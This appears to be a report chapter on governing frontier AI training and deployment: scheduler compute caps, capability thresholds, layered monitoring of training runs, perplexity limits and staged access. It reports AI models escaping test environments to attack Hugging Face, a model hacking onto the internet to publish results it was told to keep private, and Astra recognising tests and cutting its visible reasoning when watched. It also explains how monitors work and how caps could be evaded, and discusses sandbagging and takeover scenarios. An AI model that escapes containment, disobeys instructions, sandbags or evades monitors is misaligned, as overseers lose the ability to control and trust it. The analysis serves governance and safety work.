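Regulators mostly depend on developers to report their own compute. To find an undeclared run, they would need records from cloud companies, a register of large computing clusters or a tip from an employee. A company doesn't have this problem with its own staff, because they can't train anything large without getting chips from its job scheduler, the program that queues work and assigns it to machines. Schedulers on shared supercomputers already enforce quotas, usually to share the machines fairly. An AI company could set its scheduler to reject any unapproved training job above a certain size.

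The scheduler would be a change authority in ITIL's sense, at least for the small jobs it let through. It could multiply the chips requested by the hours requested, without estimating utilisation. The pretraining run in the example takes 43 million chip-hours. With a limit of one million chip-hours, a team could use 2,000 chips for 20 days without asking anyone, which at 35 per cent utilisation is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

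This limit would miss large runs if it applied to each job separately. Long runs stop for hardware failures and restart from a checkpoint, so a run may reach the scheduler as 90 one-day jobs of 480,000 chip-hours each, all below the limit. Each job would have to name the checkpoint it starts from, so that the scheduler could add up the chip-hours since the last approval and reject the third day's job. The count would return to zero when a reviewer approved a checkpoint for further work. Nightly fine-tuning could then continue for a long time before it reached a million chip-hours and needed another review.

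An approval could also cap the compute a run may use. Reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the scores keep rising, so a team that asked for 100 days may want 150. Under EU law, the developer should keep tracking its total compute and notify the Commission if the model is going to cross the notification threshold. The scheduler can stop assigning chips when the approved amount runs out, and the team keeps its latest checkpoint while it asks for more.

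The scheduler can also control work that doesn't count toward the legal totals. Evaluations need chips too, so a company could require approval for any job in which agents run commands, whatever its size. But the scheduler would rely on the engineer's description of the job, so a false description would go through if she filed training as an evaluation or left out the model whose outputs she was distilling. Someone would need to audit a sample of jobs against what they actually did, much as UNC-Chapel Hill audits its standard changes.

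A limit like this would catch an engineer who starts a large run by mistake or without permission. It would do much less to stop the people in charge, because an administrator who can set the limit can also raise it, and the chief executive can tell the administrator to do so. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building the restriction into the hardware, with tamper-proof caps on the number of operations a chip will perform and licences that an outside authority would have to renew. They want it to be possible to halt dangerous training worldwide, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI. They concede that the hardware is not ready.

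Regulatory proposals also use a figure for the speed of a whole cluster, 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the example has a fifth of that speed and would still exceed the EU's threshold for total compute in 17 days, so a cap on speed alone would not stop a developer willing to wait. A cap on total compute that the developer could not remove would. Until chips can enforce such a cap, a limit on large runs will last only as long as the people who control the scheduler want to keep it.

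## Sorting training runs by what the model can do

A team could use a thousandth of a model's pretraining compute to teach it to break into computers, and a limit on compute would let that run through. Sorting runs by what the model can do addresses the danger more directly. AI companies do this with capability thresholds, which describe in advance dangerous things a model might be able to do. Once a model can do one of them, the company has to add safeguards before going further.

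### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the laboratory work without a person |
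| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research completely |

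OpenAI's duties at High differ by ability. In biology, it must protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before its staff use the model on a large scale. In self-improvement, High requires only the protection against theft. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans a release. The equivalent rule in an IT department would require engineers to get approval before using the test environment.

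The framework covers only harm amounting to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $5.4 billion, would fall far short. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The upper two of its three tiers closely match High and Critical for biology and hacking.

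Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how reviewers read one adjective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had first reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Exploiting one such flaw falls far short of the Critical criterion that involves many critical systems. But a model also counts as Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" from a broad goal alone, and these agents had only been told to solve test problems. The attack looks like Critical behaviour if the method was new and Hugging Face was a hardened target, but like High if Hugging Face was only "reasonably hardened". Reviewers could reasonably disagree, much as two engineers might score the same change 3 or 4 for likelihood.

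OpenAI's clearest case of a model at the top level is Astra, which it had judged Critical for cybersecurity by 1 September 2026. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It instead paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Those requirements may have been the missing standard, but if so, OpenAI was writing the standard for a model it had already built. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 an update to cover the new safeguards was still only planned.

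OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the policy stricter than Rodriguez (2026) suggests in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, which presents it as permission to cut corners when others do. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

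Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, following a proposal from METR, and has revised it several times since. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind has a policy of this kind too, but in the 2025 version of its framework, all the thresholds were "Critical Capability Levels". These included one for helping attackers with modest resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A law or industry agreement that referred simply to "critical" models would therefore mean different things at different companies.

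### Choosing a tier before the run

A training run's tier should depend on what the model can do, which a developer learns only after choosing the tier and training the model. The worst example is OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement. One sign of it is that AI cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of its 2024 length, perhaps to four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have produced three new generations of model before it could be sure that it had crossed the threshold.

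One way around the problem is to use the capabilities of existing models as a minimum. A run that continues from Astra's weights starts with a model that is already Critical, so it belongs in the Critical tier however few chips it uses. This rule covers the small hacking run. For a model trained from scratch, a cautious company would assume it will be at least as capable as the strongest model the company has built with similar methods.

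The floor puts some harmless work in the top tier, such as fine-tuning Astra to write politer e-mails. OpenAI ordinarily exempts fine-tuned or distilled versions of models that did not reach High from new safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. That exemption is sensible for the e-mail run but risky for the hacking run, which is meant to increase the model's abilities. Applicants should therefore have to state on the request form what the run is meant to improve.

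A floor doesn't show whether a new model will pass the next threshold, so developers also forecast from smaller runs. Suppose a company trains three small versions of a planned model with 1, 3 and 10 per cent of the full run's compute, and they solve 2, 4 and 9 of 100 hacking problems. The score roughly doubles each time compute triples. The full run uses ten times as much compute as the largest trial, or about two more triplings, so the forecast is close to 40. If the company's threshold is 30, it should put the run in the higher tier before training starts.

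If the trials had scored 0, 0 and 0, the forecast would be nearly useless, because some skills appear suddenly, as arithmetic seemed to in early versions of GPT-3. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level, and the company starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Acting on forecasts is better than waiting for proof, but it works only for skills that the small runs already show to some degree.

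Tests at checkpoints replace some guesswork with measurements. OpenAI uses automated tests with thresholds set in advance, then follows up with slower work such as attempts by human experts. The testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

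A company should also act before a checkpoint reaches the threshold. If it tests every three weeks and the score has been rising by 5 points between tests, a trigger set at the threshold of 30 would let a model that scores 29 reach 34 before the next test. A trigger at 25 would usually prevent this, though not if the score jumped.

### When nobody can rule it out

Tests often leave a model's level in doubt, so a company has to decide whether doubt counts as a crossing. The choice matters because even repeated failures in testing can rule out very little. Suppose a model attacks a well-protected system 20 times and fails every time. By the formula used earlier for standard changes, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 14 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

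OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did in 2025 when its models began to show advanced skill in biology. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra, including isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights, but had not yet classified it as Critical. The governance framework mentions the practice of assuming a threshold has been crossed as an example of past conduct, not as a promise to repeat it.

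There is a good argument for a firm rule that a model counts as Critical whenever there is doubt. If a model counted as Critical only when tests proved it, a company would gain by testing little, because untested models would stay in the lower tier. Under the firm rule, the company has to test a model to place it in the lower tier. IT departments also treat unfamiliar changes as higher risk until they are shown to be safe.

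The rule may eventually stop sorting runs, because as models improve, fewer tests are hard enough to rule out dangerous skill, and every new model ends up in the top tier. It would be a mistake to relax the rule for that reason, since a run is no safer when the available tests are too easy. But the company would need another way to decide which of its many top-tier runs deserve the closest attention.

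### OpenAI's rules for monitoring its own work

In August 2026, OpenAI found a practical way to sort training runs by capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools.

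This rule depends on how the model compares with Sol and whether it can use tools. An engineer can answer both questions before she submits a job, because neither depends on what the run will produce. If she is continuing from Sol's weights, the comparison is trivial. Tool use matters because a model that can only write text cannot directly attack a server.

OpenAI widened the rules in October. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitors most work with models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Applied to some typical jobs, the two sets of rules come out like this:

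| Job | August rules | October rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in which Sol uses a command line | Monitored | Probably monitored |
| Reinforcement learning in which Astra solves maths problems without tools | Not necessarily | Monitored |
| A hacking test in which Astra runs commands | Monitored | Monitored |
| An employee using Codex with an older model | Only if OpenAI counts the use as high-risk | Monitored |
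| Pretraining a new model from random weights | Not covered | Little for these monitors to read |

The table includes "probably" because the strictest rule is now defined by reference to Sol's successor. The August rule covered all tool-using reinforcement learning at Sol's level, while the October rule covers "most" work above GPT-5.5 Thinking, a group that presumably includes Sol. OpenAI may have loosened the rule for Sol or only described it differently.

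The monitoring has layers, each of which examines fewer cases more closely. Small classifiers run on everything and look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass suspicious cases to another model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. An investigating agent can then reconstruct the case from the full history. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI also passes on a random 5 per cent of the unflagged activity, because it does not yet know whether the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

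In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covered. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. The 100-day reinforcement learning run in the compute example uses 20,000 chips, or 48 million chip-hours. If half of those go to generating the model's attempts, monitoring needs another 4.8 million chip-hours, which cost about $9.6 million at $2 each. That adds 10 per cent to the $96 million cost of the run. After July it would be hard to call this unaffordable, but a company would have little reason to pay it for a customer-service model with no tools.

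The rules for isolation used different criteria. OpenAI's strictest controls applied to Astra and other work related to hacking, and a significant number of Astra jobs had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. By November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls for training frontier models inside virtual machines on clusters with no internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Isolating all frontier training leaves less to argue about, because engineers no longer have to show whether a particular run is dangerous.

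A rule that covers models "at least as capable as Astra" assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. Suppose a team trains a small model that finds security flaws better than Astra but cannot write a decent letter or plan a long project. It is weaker overall, so an engineer in a hurry could in good faith classify it as below the threshold. OpenAI would do better to compare models on each dangerous skill separately and let the highest result decide the tier. The reference model also needs replacing from time to time, but a company that always names its newest model would gradually exempt older ones that are still just as dangerous.

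### Models that behave differently when tested

Every method so far relies on test results, which are useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI's framework calls it sandbagging when a model's responses to safety or capability tests differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. A sandbagging model could end up in too low a tier even if engineers read its test results correctly.

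Rodriguez reports that researchers who tested Astra found that it recognised about half the tests as tests. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This second-hand account, from a podcast that argues for slowing AI down, concerns whether Astra behaves well and is not evidence that it hid any abilities. Its hacking skill was evident enough for OpenAI to rate it Critical.

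How much does recognising half the tests distort the results? Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

observed rate of misbehaviour = share of tests not recognised × real rate

If the model recognises half the tests, the real rate is twice the observed one, and testers can correct for that. If it recognises 99 per cent, the real rate is 100 times the observed one, and a few missed cases make the estimate useless. The correction also assumes that the model recognises tests at random, but the most alarming scenarios, such as an unguarded password to a bank, may look most like tests, which would make their results the least reliable.

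OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do if it tried. The second option is another "cannot rule out" rule. Under its governance framework, OpenAI almost has to use that rule for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the middle tier for this risk if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A model that used this ability would appear not to have it, so a clean test result isn't enough to place a strong model in the lowest tier.

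### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that avoids dangerous-skill tests altogether. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over N tokens is

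log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gives the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is 0.83 and its perplexity is 2.3. It is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A lower figure is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which the company measures on its internal code. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data.

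| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

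He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought. About a week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed basing the condition for passing the first limit on how well people can monitor the models.

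One advantage of perplexity over tests of dangerous skills is that developers can measure it throughout pretraining and stop the run when it reaches the limit, as a scheduler can stop a run that has used up its chip-hours. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute limit does not. Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly improve pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and a developer might then build a much stronger model without using more chips.

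But a company that knows a model's perplexity still doesn't know what the model can do. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, that he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68, and that perplexity leaves out later training and chain-of-thought reasoning. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same although nearly three years separate them, so a perplexity limit would have treated them the same way. The small hacking run would also pass, because it starts after pretraining.

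Equal steps in perplexity don't mean equal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. If so, a company that sets its perplexity limits at even intervals would space them too widely near the minimum.

Comparing laboratories is harder still, as Pachocki accepts, because they train on different data and test on different data. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one laboratory's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its model averages 1.0 on each, for a total of 250. A rival's tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 tokens and its model averages 1.2, for a total of 240. The rival looks worse per token, yet it predicted the file better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs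 Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes instead:

bits per byte = total ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

This gives 0.36 for the first laboratory and 0.35 for the rival, which puts them in the right order. Microsoft could use the original measure only because it has the same tokenizer as OpenAI and permission to use OpenAI's test data. Measuring per byte does not solve the problem of choosing test data. A test made from OpenAI's own code may favour models trained on similar code, and a laboratory that had the test data could train on it and get an excellent but meaningless score.

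Pachocki's proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no first limit and no date. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

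A single company can still use perplexity for its own runs. By keeping the tokenizer and test data the same from one model to the next, it can tell before reinforcement learning begins whether a new pretrained model is already better than the one Astra was built on. If it is, the new model belongs in at least Astra's tier, because the same later training would probably give it at least the same skills.

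## Sorting deployments by who gets access

A model has the same abilities whether ten engineers or ten million customers can use it, but the harm it can do and the company's chance of correcting that harm both depend on who those people are. Sorting deployments by audience, meaning the people with access to the model, accounts for this difference. Audience is also easy to check, since somebody has to create the accounts.

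A model usually reaches more people in the order below, though many models stop partway.

| Audience | Harm that becomes possible | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | An agent escapes its test environment, or a thief copies the weights | It can stop the run, but not recover stolen copies |
| Selected staff | The model makes mistakes or ignores instructions in real work | It can withdraw access and restore damaged files |
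| All staff | Faulty code spreads through the company's products; a dishonest employee gains a powerful assistant | It can withdraw access, but finding every bad change takes longer |
| Chosen outside testers | Secrets leave the company; the model can damage the testers' systems | It can close accounts, but not take back what testers have learned |
| Paying customers | Strangers misuse the model on purpose; rivals train their own models on its answers | It can close accounts and tighten safeguards, but not reverse a crime |
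| The public | Far more people can misuse it, and many are hard to trace | It can switch the model off |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Users remove the refusals and run the model unobserved | It cannot recall a single copy |

Deployments with fewer users are not always less dangerous. An outside tester who can only type questions into a web page can do less damage than an engineer whose copy of the model can edit the company's code. Even selected staff can be too wide an audience for some models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an incident with a model that OpenAI trained for very long tasks. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI could withdraw its staff's access to the model,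 but that would not undo the disclosure.

Publishing the weights differs from every other step because the model can then run on machines the developer doesn't control. On its own servers, the developer can refuse a request, read what a user did or stop the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can cheaply fine-tune away the refusals without the developer knowing. A request to publish weights therefore has no backout plan, and reviewers should judge the model as if its safeguards were already gone.

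### What a canary release can find

IT departments also release new software to users in stages. In a canary release, engineers give a small share of users the new version of a program and keep the rest on the old one. They compare the two groups' error rates for an hour or a week, then either move more users to the new version or return the small group to the old one. CrowdStrike began releasing its content updates in a similar way after its outage.

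The method is good at finding common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one person in a group of *n* runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A group of 1,000 users is almost certain to find a fault that affects one user in 100. But if one customer in 100,000 would use a new model to attack a hospital, a group of 1,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. The company would need about 300,000 users for a 95 per cent chance. Ten million customers would include about 100 such people.

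A canary release is even worse at catching misuse if the company gives access first to users it trusts, because that leaves out the people it most needs to learn about. An attacker also has no reason to do anything suspicious in the first week. Staged release is good for finding faults in the model, which can turn up in anyone's work, but it is a poor way to learn how people will abuse it.

### OpenAI's three stages

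In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different safeguards in each. The fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | They train, test and use it inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
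| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

The safety review before each move covers both the model and the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it concentrates on containing the model. Its Control Room system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier models stops too, which is the right default. In the September incident, a person was reviewing the case within 20 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the work stopped, and the switch was not the cause of the delay. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically,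 without waiting for a person to decide, if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal systems. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits, and replays old Codex sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. It also installs classifiers that block help with hacking and biological weapons, configured as they are for customers.

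Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use, which serve the same purpose as the error rates in a canary release. After launch, its investigators look for misuse across several accounts, since someone planning an attack may use more than one.

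Models can have wider access than the people who check on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from inside, with access to checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But a model in internal deployment can read OpenAI's Slack, while Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can.

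### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical for hacking, and released it two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), access went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders. Customers on most paid plans, and developers who build products on OpenAI's models, would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan would not get Astra at all. The reason may have been cost as much as danger, because large models are expensive to run.

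A few days with the first users is long enough to notice crashes and wrongly refused requests, but hardly long enough to learn about misuse, particularly when those users are vetted defenders. The restriction on hacking functions probably did more for safety than the order of release. It gave customers and trusted testers different versions of Astra, so both groups could use the model on the same day without getting the same help.

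Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety at OpenAI, told reporters that the new security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

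Restricting access can prevent defenders from doing valuable work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which two EU cyber bodies used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. A national cyber agency can get onto a list of trusted users more easily than a hospital with two security staff, though the hospital may need the help more. OpenAI has since added another version for specialists. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported on 5 November that the company had built an Astra model meant to keep research on security flaws "in scope", that is, within the systems the user has permission to test.

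### Why a small audience can be the riskiest

Sorting by audience assumes that fewer users mean less risk. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents in Transformer to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't on board.

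The number of users is also a poor measure of how much a group can do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. Suppose 20 researchers start 5,000 agents each in a month, while 10,000 customers start ten each. Both groups run 100,000 agents. If customer safeguards reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure a hundredfold, as they did in OpenAI's simulation of the July evaluation, the 20 researchers' agents would make as many attempts as those of a million customers. The ratio would probably be much lower in ordinary research than in a hacking test, but the number of users would still be misleading.

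Suppose a company makes a copy of its best model with the refusals removed, called a helpful-only model, and gives it to five executives. The request might look routine, because testers need such copies to measure what a model can do. But the executives could tell it to search staff messages for whoever has been talking to a regulator, break into a rival's systems, or plan a campaign against a politician who wants stricter rules. A released model should refuse much of this, and if it didn't, some of its many users would probably notice and tell a journalist. The five executives would have no reason to tell anyone, because they benefit. Staff could withdraw the executives' access in seconds, but those staff work for them.

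### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that internal use is a danger of its own. A system that only its developer's staff can use may have weaker safeguards than a released one and more permission to change code and run commands. The company may also use it to help develop the next model, which would be better at developing the one after that. If this loop runs fast enough, the company could pull far ahead of everyone else before any outsider noticed. The paper warns that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could gain a hold on the company's systems, or that a small group could use the models to overthrow a government.

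Part of this has begun to happen. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. The coup is a scenario, and Apollo offers no case of executives trying anything like it. A coup also needs soldiers and officials willing to cooperate, or machines that can replace them.

The risk of insiders misusing a model depends largely on how far it is ahead of what everyone else can use. Outsiders got access to Astra 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical. Five people with a four-week lead could do serious damage to a rival or a critic, but probably could not take over a country. The lead could be much longer for a model the company never means to release, like the research model involved in July.

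OpenAI's newer rules address part of Apollo's April 2025 complaint. The classifiers that apply to customers now apply to staff too, and the company monitors all use of internally deployed frontier models. But these measures mainly target misbehaving models, leaks and criminals, and a helpful-only copy exists to bypass refusals. Apollo wants companies to limit access according to need, check models for scheming before staff use them, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment, with a team to enforce the rules. The board would resemble a change advisory board for staff access.

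### What the law requires

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but the review it requires applies to models used "extensively internally". If only five executives use a model, they could argue that their use is not extensive. The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive.

The law sets no minimum standard for what the developer does about the risk. Transformer reports that the regular summaries of internal risk go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where one adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but lawmakers removed that requirement after companies objected. A worrying summary would not give the governor power to force the company to change anything. Transformer also quotes an interpretation of the state laws under which a developer would not have had to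 report the Hugging Face attack as an incident. California can still go to court, and in November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The EU's AI Act attaches most of a model developer's duties to placing the model on the market, which seems to mean releasing it. Its preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes, but adds that the duties for models with systemic risk should always apply. The preamble also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A new model that writes code for the company's existing products looks like more than a prototype, though a company could argue otherwise. Apollo Research examined more than twenty enacted and proposed American and European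 legal texts, and concluded only that some could be read to cover internal use.

OpenAI's governance framework is narrower than the Californian text seems to allow, since California's duty concerns catastrophic risk from internal use in general. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal use, but for internal use it covers only risks that come from circumventing oversight. That includes a model that evades its monitors, but may not include an executive who uses an obedient model to gain power.

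### What an access request should state

IT departments know that a small group of users can pose the greatest risk. A firm may have 5,000 ordinary accounts and three administrator accounts, and its auditors will spend more time on the administrator accounts because their users can change almost anything, including the logs.

A request to deploy a model should name the model version, any disabled safeguards, the systems the model can reach, and how many agents each user may run. A request for "Astra with customer settings, 4,000 staff, no access to source code" carries less risk than one for "Astra with refusals removed, five executives, access to staff messages", although it covers 800 times as many people.

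It should also state what the users can already do without the model. A junior tester with a helpful-only copy might use it to break into a system, and her manager could dismiss her for it. A chief executive with the same copy already controls the budget, the servers and the jobs of the people who read the monitoring alerts.

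## Who approves, on what evidence, and who can refuse

A complete and accurate request can still go to someone who has no power to refuse it. Reviewers can hold four different powers. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. An authoriser can let the work start. Someone with a veto can stop the work but cannot start it alone. An auditor examines decisions afterwards, when the harm may already have happened.

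A person's power over a training run depends on whether she can start it on her own and whether it can go ahead if she objects. Titles such as "safety board" don't show this. At the third stage of Wendy's reforms, nobody had to authorise a change, but any colleague who read the chat channel could veto it by objecting in time. A member of a board that only advises can neither start a change nor stop one, however senior she is.

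The power to reverse a decision is as good as a veto when the company can still undo it. A director who learns on Friday that staff got access to a model on Monday can have the access withdrawn, but she can do nothing useful if the company published the weights on Monday.

### Who holds each power at the laboratories

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He or his designee can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

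ITIL gives change advisory boards an advisory role. OpenAI's internal review is also advisory, even for its most dangerous models, where many IT departments would require the board's consent. OpenAI's framework requires a formal change management process for the company's systems, and several people must approve any change to critical infrastructure, but the chief executive can release a model alone.

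The group does have one power of its own. It can decide whether the framework covers a doubtful case, much as an IT change manager can choose a change's class. But the chair makes any final decision the group needs, and leadership appoints the chair.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind divided the powers differently in their 2025 policies:

| | Advises | Authorises | Can veto or reverse | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
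| IT department | Change advisory board | Change manager or another change authority | The board, where the firm requires its consent | Change managers after the event; outside auditors by sampling |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board of directors | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, by withholding agreement | An outside reviewer, about once a year |
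| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body, before general release | The same body | Its AGI Safety Council |

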